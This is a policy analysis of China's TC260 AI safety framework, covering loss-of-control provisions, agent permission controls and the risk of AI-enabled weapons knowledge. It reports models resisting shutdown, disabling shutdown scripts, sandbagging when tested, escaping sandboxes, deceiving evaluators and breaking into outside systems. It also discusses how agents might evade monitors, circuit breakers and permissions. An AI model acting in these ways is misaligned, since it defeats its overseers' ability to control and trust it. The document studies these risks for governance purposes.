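In the introduction to the principles, the drafters call for active study of "consensus norms" for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but they don't yet create any such norms. The idea isn't entirely new, because Zhang and colleagues report that version 2.0 already included a call for more consensus on tackling loss of control together.

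The passage also doesn't define "catastrophic". Zhang and colleagues use the word for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disaster relief. An accident could meet that definition without any AI escaping human control. Chinese officials may not mean human extinction, even if readers used to debates about it would assume so.

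Principle 1.5, on "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", dates from version 2.0. In version 3.0 it ends with the aim that AI should "always" remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). This is better read as a goal than as a literal requirement, because the principle contains no test for whether a developer has met it. If it were a literal requirement, one lasting failure anywhere would violate it.

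Principle 1.1 of version 3.0 calls for timely measures against risks to individual rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development". The corresponding principle in version 1.0 covered only the first three. The introduction to the principles in version 3.0 still makes the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Principle 1.1 itself begins by encouraging developers, and the drafters evidently see no contradiction in also listing a threat to humanity there.

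Two Chinese scholars put more weight on human survival in their commentaries on version 2.0. These are expert opinions, not official text. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development. Hong also considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. In a passage translated by Sheehan and Singer, Hong wrote that version 2.0 had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy considerations. Hong's examples were AI used to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, so the term covers more than the escape scenario.

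Wang Yingchun called version 2.0 a "major leap" and thought the new principle was its significant change. Wang said the document is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Listing human survival alongside social stability, a daily concern of Chinese officials, may make the scenario easier for them to accept, but it also makes it harder to tell how much they care about the extreme case by itself.

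Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as useful but imperfect evidence of how policy will develop. They also see a political reason for taking the scenario seriously, because an AI that escaped human control would escape the Communist Party's control too. An official could worry about that without having a view on superintelligence.

### Stopping a system that resists

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Framework's countermeasures are consistent with this view because they rest on the assumption that people can keep or regain control if they build the right mechanisms beforehand.

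The most general provision is in an appendix called "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", which TC260 added in version 2.0. The appendix lists human control first. Sheehan and Singer quote its requirement for a control system at "critical stages", so that humans keep "the final decision-making authority". Jiang reports that the appendix also calls for value alignment, meaning that a system's behaviour should match human values.

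Version 3.0 still has the appendix. According to OhmyNews, the appendix includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, so "trustworthy" has a diplomatic meaning there as well as a technical one. The May 2026 policy on agents has a similar provision on human authority, under which users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, as Outlook India reported.

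Humans can exercise final authority only if the system pauses for approval and a reviewer has enough time and knowledge to judge the request. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the reviews would take more than 83 hours, or a full working day for about ten people. Limiting human control to critical stages avoids this problem, but someone has to decide in advance which stages are critical, and a harmful plan might consist entirely of steps that look routine.

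The measure would fail less visibly if the escape scenario occurred. A person would still approve every important decision, but might rely on false information from the system. Zaobao argues that the people who approve an action must be able to understand what the system is about to do. That is difficult if the system has just become much more capable than its reviewers.

The circuit breakers and "one-click control" in version 2.0 are meant for extreme situations. A circuit breaker acts automatically when a limit is exceeded, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall. For an AI system, the limit could apply to spending, outgoing connections or attempts to change its own permissions.

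This assumes the designers know what to measure and where to set the limit. They also have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. If a service runs a million agent sessions a day and the breaker wrongly stops one in a thousand, it will interrupt customers a thousand times a day, and the operator will be tempted to raise the limit. A leap in intelligence would make things worse, because a more capable system might do serious harm while staying below a limit designed for a weaker one.

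The system must also be unable to alter or disable the breaker. TC260 acknowledges this difficulty in version 3.0, which mentions models that changed or disabled their own shutdown scripts. The proposed countermeasures rely on people being able to control and interrupt a system's operations and on safety tests being valid, and TC260 warns that such behaviour calls all three into question.

One-click control leaves the decision to a person. The phrase could mean shutting a system down, disconnecting it or only restricting what it can do. In each case, somebody has to notice the problem and have the authority to act, and the command has to reach every machine involved. Noticing the problem can be hard. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told 央视新闻 that Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it during the intrusion. A victim in that position can't use one-click control, because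 the agent belongs to someone else.

Self-replication would defeat one-click control most directly. If a system has made a hundred copies and the command reaches ninety-nine of them, the last one can replicate again. Open-weight models have this weakness from release. TC260 writes in version 3.0 that these models' safety mechanisms can be removed or bypassed and that nobody can update or repair all copies at once. This matters especially in China, where developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models.

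Version 2.0 also includes version rollback among its measures for developers, according to Geopolitechs. Returning to an earlier model is a sensible response to a bad update, but it helps only if the earlier model is safe and the newer one has not left copies or stolen credentials elsewhere.

All of these measures are hard to time. Switching off an AI system that helps run a hospital or a power grid can cause harm, so it makes sense to reserve drastic steps for extreme situations. But the controls would be most reliable early, when there is the least evidence for using them, and an official who waits for proof that a situation is extreme may act only after the system has acquired resources and copied itself.

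After the July incident, OpenAI said it had isolated the models involved, paused some training and strengthened its network isolation and monitoring. Zaobao notes that an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities and risks, did not assess how well these steps worked. A developer can also isolate a model only while the developer still controls the machines running it.

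## Loss of control in AI agents

The clause on AI escaping human control describes a possible future event. By September 2026, TC260 could also describe behaviour that developers and testers had already seen. Wen Yuheng told 央视新闻 that AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks began at the end of 2025. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, told 央视新闻 that there are now real cases to investigate for some risks that people used to discuss through scenarios.

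### The reported cases

TC260 puts most of its evidence in two boxes in version 3.0. One box covers the "risk of unexpected autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为风险) and accompanies entry 2.1.1(d), which is about models that behave unexpectedly.

The box describes models that continued a task after a user told them to shut down. Other models detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. Still others left their isolated environment to improve their test scores and broke into real systems outside it.

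TC260 attributes these cases to "industry reports" (业界相关报道) and names no company, model or date. Readers can't verify the cases or tell how often they happened from the box alone. The committee concludes, fairly cautiously, that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour may defeat safety constraints, let models evade human intervention and lead to the abuse of system permissions.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are better documented. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July and also deceived evaluators, all without human instruction, according to a UN scientific panel's briefing summarised by 央视新闻. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Kimi case makes it harder for Chinese officials to treat loss of control as an American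 problem.

According to 央视新闻, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a state-run portal for health insurance statistics without authorisation in June and opened non-public files. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, more than two months later, by email to a public mailbox. The broadcaster doesn't report when OpenAI found out.

The title of the UN panel's briefing on the July incident refers to the risk of losing human control. *AI に仕事を任せたら、勝手に会社の外へ出た* (2026), a set of slides for companies by Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the Japanese firm Miyake, blames the year's incidents on how people had designed the controls, not on a "rebellion" by AI. These views are compatible, since bad design can cause people to lose control. Zeng Yi, the AI professor at Renmin University, also told 央视新闻 that thorough guardrails and solid outside supervision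 would have prevented most such incidents.

Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, a consultancy's account based on outside investigations, reports that some safeguards were disabled or ineffective in July and that some tasks encouraged the agents to find another route. The incident is strong evidence that agents will sometimes break rules to finish a task, but these test conditions make it weaker evidence of how often they would do so in a product with all its safeguards switched on.

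### Ordinary faults and autonomous attacks

Entry 2.2.1 covers agents specifically, and its four groups of risk are mostly less dramatic. Wang Lingyi's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The user asks for a trip to Shanghai next week on a budget of 5,000 yuan. The agent then has to read a calendar, compare prices, place an order and pay.

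If the agent can also delete emails or pay any bill, it has a permissions problem, even if it never uses that access. A planning fault could be as simple as misunderstanding which week the user meant. TC260 lists such misreadings of intent in the same entry as attacks that replace the agent's goal with the attacker's own. In a tool-use fault, the booking service might return false data because somebody has tampered with it. Memory faults can take longer to appear. Mondaq describes an attacker who repeatedly feeds a travel agent false fares, so that it later approves orders at the wrong price.

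Many of these failures begin with an attacker or a careless administrator, but entry 2.2.3(c) describes an attack with no human attacker. It is listed under AI's impact on cybersecurity, after entries on attackers who need less skill and defences that fall behind. An agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, "spontaneously" forms an intention to attack (自发生成网络攻击意图) and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

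"Intention" is a strong word for a technical document, but the entry links the attack to completing a task, as entry 2.1.1(d) does with other rule-breaking.

In the accompanying box, TC260 ties the concern to models becoming much better at writing code and planning long tasks while developers have given agents access to networks, programs and files. If behavioural constraints, isolation and live monitoring are inadequate, an agent can act directly on bad reasoning. TC260 reports that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. As in the other box, it describes the source only in general terms.

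The box would be more useful if it separated a model's simulated attack inside a closed test from its leaving the test. The attack shows that the model has the skill, while leaving the test shows that it may use such a skill where nobody wanted it to, which is more relevant to loss of control.

### The agent policy of May 2026

The policy opinion on agents came out on 8 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it was not a response to that incident. Wang Lingyi reports that the policy defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act.

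The Straits Times reports that "operational loss of control" appears in a list of security risks, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. This makes it look like a fault for engineers to fix rather than a contest between AI and humanity.

The lawyers at Mondaq describe the general idea in more detail, drawing on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. They consider an agent out of control when it keeps departing from its function and authorised scope while it runs, so one bad answer to a bad input doesn't qualify. Their examples include an agent that has to cut costs and deletes a company's backups, and a compromised agent that copies itself and uses up more and more computing resources. The escape clause also includes self-replication, so the boundary between the two concerns is less clear than the policy's wording suggests.

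The policy calls on developers to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. The agent that deletes backups shows how these abilities differ:

- To detect the problem, the developer needs monitoring that notices an unusual number of deletions.
- To intervene, somebody has to be able to pause the task or correct the instruction while the agent is running.
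- Blocking means that the storage system refuses further deletions, whatever the agent asks for.
- Recovery requires another copy of the files in a place the agent could not reach.

A slow alarm can greatly increase the damage. If an agent deletes 200 files a minute and the alarm takes ten minutes to reach an administrator, the company will have lost 2,000 files by then. Wang Lingyi suggests delaying any deletion of more than 100 files by five minutes and notifying the administrator immediately. If the administrator cancels the deletion in that time, the company loses none of those files. But this rule would miss an agent that deleted files in batches of 99, so the system would also have to count deletions over a longer period.

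Even with monitoring, some actions can't be undone. While a company can restore a deleted file from a copy, it can't undo a leak of medical records once an outsider has seen them. For irreversible actions, the developer has to rely on the earlier abilities.

Wang Lingyi reports that the policy leaves the final say to users and also limits an agent to what its user has authorised. This limit is clearer for the flight budget than for an instruction such as "sort out my travel", which leaves the agent to guess what the user would accept. An agent that books a non-refundable hotel may stay within its instructions but still make a decision that the user wanted to make themselves.

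Wang also distinguishes between an agent's ability to reason, its ability to act and its authority to make decisions with legal or financial consequences. A system can reason very well without having any such authority. Shanghai has applied this idea in trial rules for agents that help supervise government procurement. The agents may assist the body with the legal power to decide, but they may not replace it.

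A user's final say over an agent may not entitle the agent to operate other companies' apps. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe a case before the Guangzhou Internet Court over software that could read and operate another company's app on a user's behalf. In a preliminary order, the court told the defendant to stop distributing the software and bypassing the platform's technical controls. The lawyers infer from the order a principle of "double authorisation", in which an agent needs permission from both the user and the app it operates.

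### An agent's life cycle in Appendix 2

Appendix 2 of version 3.0, a risk management framework for agents, takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, far more than the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI. According to Wang Lingyi, version 3.0 considers agent risks in design, deployment, the user's instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement. Zeng Yi told CCTV News that the whole cycle matters because different risks can appear at any stage, including when a service ends.

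Identity comes early in the cycle. According to 央视新闻, each agent should have a unique identifier with matching credentials. Zeng gives two reasons, prevention and tracing. The July incident, in which Thoughtworks says roughly 700 agents received instructions to attack Hugging Face, shows why tracing matters. If agents all share one account, an investigator sees only one user. With separate identities, the logs can show which agent opened which file, provided that the agents haven't taken each other's credentials.

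China has begun to build infrastructure for identifying AI agents. Wang Lingyi describes a platform launched in September 2026 by CNNIC, which manages China's internet domain names. The platform verifies an agent's identity and helps other systems find it, but it doesn't approve the agent's actions. For example, a valid identity shows who is asking for a payment, but not whether they should get it.

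**Least privilege** means that an agent gets only the access its task requires. CCTV News (央视新闻) reports that version 3.0 calls for permissions to match the task's needs. The second part of the Mondaq article advises companies to limit access by time and context as well, and to stop several agents from sharing one powerful account.

The principle becomes harder to apply when agents delegate work. Suppose a personal assistant passes the Shanghai trip to a travel agent, which passes it to a flight agent, which passes it to a payment agent. If each allows the next one 20% more money as a margin, the budget of 5,000 yuan grows to 6,000, then 7,200, then 8,640. No agent has made a large error, but the last one can spend 73% more than the user allowed. Wang's solution is to forbid agents from passing on more authority than they received, so the payment agent could spend at most 5,000 yuan, however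 long the chain was.

央视新闻 reports that human approval is compulsory at key decision points. Mondaq suggests that companies sort agents into four levels, from read-only assistants that summarise documents to agents that can make payments, give treatment advice or change production systems. It recommends spot checks afterwards for low risks and confirmation at key points for medium ones. For high-risk or irreversible steps, a person should approve the action beforehand, two people should check it, or a person should carry it out. An agent could then compare fares without asking but would need approval to buy a ticket.

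Frequent approval requests can weaken human control, so a record that somebody clicked "yes" is not good evidence that a person was in control. Wang warns that people who have to click "allow" at every step will become numb to the question, and Mondaq advises companies to audit whether their reviewers actually review. In slides, Watanabe classes an incident at the UK institute, in which the model Mythos 5 made use of human approval, as a failure at the boundary of decision-making.

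**Retirement** is the easiest stage to neglect because the agent is no longer useful and nobody is watching it. Its credentials may still work, and its memory may still contain private data. Mondaq gives the example of an administrator's agent that keeps a login credential in its memory, which later allows an ordinary user to make it create an unauthorised account. That agent is still in service, but an abandoned one with the same memory would pose the same problem. Wang's rule that an agent's identity may last while its permissions expire with each task would help, since fewer permissions would be left to revoke at retirement.

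### The mandatory standard and other agent rules

Outlook India reported in September 2026 that a mandatory national standard on agent safety was being drafted. The standard could make these recommendations conditions for selling a product, but it doesn't bind companies while it is being drafted, and it may not include all of Appendix 2.

It is easy to confuse with *智能体行为安全要求* (2025) ("Security requirements for the behaviour of agents"), which the China Software Industry Association published in October 2025. The association's document has a code beginning with T, which marks an association standard. The word "requirements" in its title doesn't make it compulsory for the whole industry.

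Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the state research institute CAICT, launched a self-discipline pact on agents on 4 November 2026, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They promised risk assessments, monitoring, behavioural controls and automatic cut-offs, and accepted that users should have final control over important matters. The pact attributes behavioural loss of control to technical flaws or outside attacks. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task fits this description only if its way of pursuing goals counts as a technical flaw.

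MIIT's notice on devices has more practical force because it builds on the ministry's licensing powers. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) explains that the notice covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with pre-installed agents. Before a device gets network access, testers check whether it works properly with the agent and assess the risk of fraud. Each agent should also have a unique identity code.

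The notice also covers upgrades. Before releasing a new version of an agent, a company must submit a plan to MIIT giving the timing, number of users, uses and data protection measures. After the upgrade it submits a report, and experts assess the result before the company may formally offer the service. This addresses a weakness of one-off approval. As Wang Lingyi points out, an agent that could only read emails in the morning may be able to send them by the afternoon because somebody installed a new tool, even though the product's name hasn't changed.

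### Whether permissions would stop an escape

The controls in Appendix 2 are clearly useful against ordinary failures. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction can do less damage with access to one calendar than with access to a bank account. It is less obvious whether the controls would help against an AI trying to escape human control.

One view is that an AI agent's escape begins as an ordinary permissions failure, which engineers can prevent with ordinary methods. A permission check works the same way whatever the agent's reasons. Wang calls alignment a soft constraint, since a model can misunderstand its goal or fall for a malicious instruction. Wang considers permissions, credentials and isolated environments hard limits because they operate outside the model. The early steps of the escape scenario also require access to resources or systems. An agent can't rent a server for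 a copy of itself without money or an account, and it can't influence a power grid without a connection to one.

Watanabe and Zeng both blame the 2026 incidents on inadequate controls, which gives this answer some support. Thoughtworks concludes that an agent must not be able to rewrite its own limits or stop mechanism.

The opposite answer starts from entry 2.1.1(d), which describes models that take permissions nobody gave them. A permission system is software and can have flaws. Suppose it refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. If an agent makes such a request by mistake once in 10,000 tasks, only one task in a million ends in unauthorised access, which many businesses would accept. But an agent that keeps trying has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300.

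If the developer suspends an agent after five refusals, the agent's chance of success falls to about 5%. Permissions therefore work much better when combined with the detection and blocking that the May policy calls for. But this calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. A very capable system might find one flaw that it can exploit every time, and then there would be no refusals to detect.

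An agent could also cause harm without exceeding its permissions. Companies are likely to grant more access to a model that has done well in safety tests. If the model hid dangerous abilities in those tests, its access would still be authorized, and the permission system would not block harmful actions within those permissions.

Some systems fall outside the scheme. A copy on a stolen server has no registered identity, and its requests don't go to a reviewer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide what it may do. The Kimi K3 case and the July intrusion both began in tests, so a check on finished phones would have come too late for either.

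The first answer is more convincing for current agents, because they still depend on accounts, computers and credentials that people can withhold. The second is stronger for a system that is already much more capable than its supervisors or out of their reach. Permissions can make the first steps of an escape much harder, but they do little to help people regain control afterwards.

The value of these controls also depends on who tests them. Zeng wants neutral bodies between government and industry to look for problems that companies have missed, since companies don't fully know the newest risks either. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, although Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. An outside assessor could let a model attack its own permission system in a closed environment to see whether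 the limits hold, which neither an identity code nor an approval log can establish.

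## Weapons knowledge that gets out of control

Permissions that limit an agent to what its user has authorised do little to stop a user who wants to build a weapon. TC260 addresses this danger in version 2.0's entry on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

### From training data to a weapon

Jiang quotes much of the entry in English. According to the entry, AI models learn from broad datasets that may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems also have tools that retrieve further documents. Extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to acquire know-how and "even to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. That would undermine existing control regimes and make every region less secure.

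The point about training data is hard to dispute, because weapons science overlaps with the science behind medicines, pesticides and power stations. Sheehan and Singer say the entry may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses.

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model use documents outside its training data, including papers published after its training ended. The system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. An untrained user may benefit even more from the model's explanation than from the search, since a specialist paper is of little use to someone who can't follow it.

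The step from knowledge to a working weapon is the most doubtful part of the chain. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) notes that terrorists since 9/11 have only experimented with crude weapons of this kind, which killed few people. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that turning AI-generated knowledge into a biological weapon still takes specialised expertise and laboratory work.

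But AI could add a lot of risk without helping in the laboratory. Suppose a plot has four planning stages, each with a 50% chance of success for an untrained group, and a laboratory stage with a 5% chance. The group completes all five about 0.3% of the time. If AI raises each planning stage to 90% and does nothing for the laboratory stage, the group succeeds about 3.3% of the time. Nearly every attempt still fails, but success is about ten times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

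The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that AI developers, in their own reports, and the British and American AI institutes now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several AI companies have restricted their systems because they couldn't rule out that a model might help novices work towards chemical or biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that a model does give such help.

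"Control regimes" presumably means the treaties and export controls that limit these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has 189 member states, according to *Новата опасност* (2026) on the Bulgarian news site fakti.bg. Export controls work best on physical things, because a customs officer can stop a shipment of equipment. Anyone can copy a model file, though, and a chatbot's answer doesn't pass through customs.

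### What changed after version 1.0

Version 1.0 had an entry on the same danger, with a different emphasis. The table compares the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, with the passages of version 2.0 that Jiang quotes.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the entry | Misuse of "dual-use items and technologies" | Loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities |
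| Who might do harm | "Non-experts" | Extremists or terrorists |
| Source of the knowledge | Not explained | Broad training data and retrieval tools |
| What is in danger | National, economic and public health security | Existing control regimes, and peace and security in all regions |

Version 1.0 uses the term "dual-use items", which comes from export control and fits equipment such as centrifuges better than information from a chatbot. Version 2.0 refers instead to "knowledge and capabilities", which is closer to what an AI model spreads. The focus also shifts from skill to motive. A trained chemist who joins a terrorist group fits the description in version 2.0 but isn't a "non-expert", the term used in version 1.0. Version 1.0 does mention terrorism, but in the neighbouring entry on crime, alongside gambling and drugs.

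The change in the last row may matter most for diplomacy. Version 1.0 presented the danger mainly as a threat to a country's own security. Version 2.0 presents it as a threat to everyone, which makes it a more natural subject for international talks.

OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, but its commentary doesn't quote any wording on weapons, so it is weak evidence about this entry. Version 3.0 gives much more attention to cyber weapons, which shared an entry with the other weapons in version 1.0. TC260 now describes a "spread of cyberattack capabilities" (网络攻击能力扩散), in which an attacker can carry out a complex attack by giving orders in ordinary language, or even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on.

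In autumn 2026, Chinese regulators also proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The draft was open for public comment at the time.

### Excluding sensitive data from training

The main technical countermeasure is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In version 1.0, TC260 asked developers to ensure "exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", with the same weapons as examples, and Sheehan and Singer quote nearly the same phrase from 2.0. Version 2.0 added retrieval tools to the description of the danger, but this countermeasure still covers only training data.

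Developers first have to decide what counts as sensitive. Version 2.0 traces the danger to "foundational knowledge", which could include a lot of university chemistry. A model without that knowledge would be useless to most chemists. If developers exclude only documents about weapons themselves, the model remains useful but still has the foundational knowledge.

Even with a clear definition, dangerous documents are hard to separate from harmless ones. Suppose a training set has ten million scientific documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a filter classifies 99% of both kinds correctly. It removes 990 dangerous documents and misses ten. It also removes about 100,000 harmless ones, roughly a hundred for each dangerous one, and many of those will be papers on vaccines or toxicology. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous documents but remove more research useful to medicine.

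Filtering removes documents but leaves the general science, which a model that reasons well might use to work out some of the missing facts. TC260 cited the unexpected progress of reasoning models as one reason for writing version 2.0, so this weakness is probably growing.

There is some evidence on how much filtering training data achieves, though it comes from hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, removed cyber-related data from a new model's training while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

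The filter therefore doubled the share of the test that the model missed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so general progress from one model to the next can outweigh what a filter removes. Filtering may work better for weapons than for hacking, which builds on the ordinary coding skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. If building a weapon depends more on particular facts, removing those facts should reduce the model's ability more, but the result for one cyber model can't confirm this guess.

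A model can also regain missing knowledge after training, because anyone who connects it to a search tool can give it the documents that its developer filtered out. This can happen with a closed model too, but the company can at least restrict the tools and watch for suspicious requests. Version 1.0 calls on providers to take measures of this kind by removing features that people might abuse, keeping the service within its intended scope and tracing its end use.

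Those controls disappear once somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that users can also fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on material of their choice. TC260 recognised part of this in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that open-source base models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'"

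Filtering has one advantage for open-weight models. Removing a model's refusals restores access to any dangerous information in its training data, but if that information was filtered out, the user has to find and supply it. An expert may do this easily, but a non-expert, the kind of user version 1.0 focused on, may not know what to look for.

TC260 describes a related problem in version 3.0, in an entry on data handling. Knowledge and sensitive information from the training data remain hidden in a model's parameters, and they may leak if the model hasn't "forgotten" them or if a user coaxes them out. The entry is about leaks of data and personal information, but weapons knowledge would leak in the same way. This is a reason to filter such knowledge out before training, since deleting it from a finished model is harder.

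In 央视新闻's interview on version 3.0, the presenter said that version 3.0 draws red lines for open-source models by naming prohibited conduct in downloading and using them. A company's compliance department can check whether the company follows such rules, but a terrorist who downloads a model in private has little reason to obey them.

Restrictions on models can also hurt defenders. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the company analysed it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A public health laboratory investigating an unusual outbreak could easily have the same problem with a model that knows little about dangerous viruses.

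### The July 2026 evaluation

The best Chinese evidence on this danger comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a team at Peking University. They studied how the limits of biosecurity shift when AI moves from processing information to guiding physical experiments. China Science Daily's *敲响警钟* (2026) describes their evaluation, which covered the whole process from an AI agent's plan to a laboratory test.

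The researchers tested 11 commercial language models, assuming a user with no background in biochemistry who could set up an AI agent and give it general tools and publicly available knowledge modules. They then checked whether the Common Mechanism would flag the resulting designs. This free, open-source tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science helps DNA suppliers screen their orders.

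All 11 models produced designs that got past the screening tool. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also produced fairly complete step-by-step laboratory instructions.

The team then tested whether such plans work in a controlled laboratory, using harmless sequences in place of dangerous ones for four proteins. All four attempts succeeded, and sequencing confirmed that the products were as expected.

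The screening result is the strongest part of the evaluation. All 11 models got past the screening tool, so the fault probably lies with the tool rather than with one careless developer, and the researchers see a systemic weakness in how DNA screening works. The evaluation also shows a limit of filtering training data. The agents could draw on public knowledge modules, and even perfect filtering would not have closed that route.

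The laboratory result is easier to overinterpret. It shows that the plans were physically sound, but the researchers carried them out, not the imagined user with no training. RAND's objection about laboratory skill therefore still stands, though it is weaker now that two models can write out much of the procedure. China Science Daily also reports no comparison with people who had only a search engine, so it is hard to tell how much of the ability came from AI. And a harmless protein in a test tube is very different from a weapon that someone could produce in quantity and spread.

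The researchers' advice has four parts:

- Developers should test for high-risk biological abilities before they release a model.
- Safeguards should cover everything an agent does during a task, and not only the user's question and the final answer.
- Screening tools should get better at recognising orders designed with AI to evade them. Suppliers also need methods that protect customers' privacy, and they should share more information.
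- Policymakers should create a standardised governance framework.

The second item follows from the use of agents. A filter that checks only the question may classify it as harmless, while the risk arises twenty steps later, when the agent combines what it has found.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is.

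Screening is attractive because it works at the point where a digital plan has to become a physical object, regardless of whether the customer learned from a filtered model, an unfiltered one or a library book. For a government that can't recall open-weight models, screening is probably a better intervention than filtering training data.

China recommends that companies carry out screening before a design is made into a molecule, but does not require it, according to a press summary of a 2026 feature in *Nature*. This evidence is second-hand, and a later rule may have changed the position.

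If screening is voluntary and 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, a dishonest customer only has to find the one that doesn't. Suppliers that screen also have to pay for staff and accept delays, while a competitor that doesn't screen can deliver faster. A legal requirement would remove that advantage, at least within one country.

Compulsory screening wouldn't be enough by itself, since the July evaluation found that designs could pass the check. A law requiring every supplier to use an inadequate tool would add little protection. Better tools and a legal duty to use them would each be more effective if combined. China Science Daily doesn't report that the researchers called for compulsory screening, and their recommendations deal mainly with making screening work.

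The researchers point out that an order can reveal which drug a company is developing, so customers don't want suppliers to share sequences with each other. But if suppliers share nothing, a customer rejected by one can go to another.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI models built for biology. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), researchers from six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, warn that current models can create sequences that evade this software. They add that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. TC260's exclusion of sensitive data is especially problematic for these models, because a tool for studying viruses needs training data about viruses.

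### Terrorists, scientists and states

The passage Jiang quotes from version 2.0 names extremists and terrorists as the people who might misuse weapons knowledge. It doesn't mention states, which have run the largest weapons programmes, or scientists who already work with dangerous organisms.

The drafters do sometimes accuse states. In both 1.0 and 3.0, they blame certain countries for using export controls to disrupt the supply of chips and software. State security minister Chen Yixin was even more direct in September 2026. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article in which Chen listed six risks from AI, including hostile propaganda, American models that make cyberattacks easier, and the use of AI in war. The summary presents foreign powers as rivals in technology and warfare, and doesn't include the spread of weapons knowledge among the six risks.

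Leaving states out of the weapons entry is defensible. A government with a weapons programme already employs experts, so a chatbot's explanation probably helps it less than it would help a small group of amateurs. Treaties also deal with states directly. Finally, the Framework is largely advice to companies, which can refuse customers but have no way to inspect a foreign army.

The omission also makes cooperation easier, because Chinese and American officials can agree, without accusing each other, that terrorists should not have biological weapons. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by "non-state actors" such as terrorist organisations and transnational crime groups. The collection came partly out of talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the mediation group Humanitarian Dialogue.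 One essay is about whether China and the United States can contain such misuse.

Scientists from both countries took a similar position in April. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell were among those who met in London and called on governments to act together against AI cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Their most specific warning, which concerned cyberattacks rather than biology, was that non-state actors with limited skills might acquire some state-level means of attack within a year.

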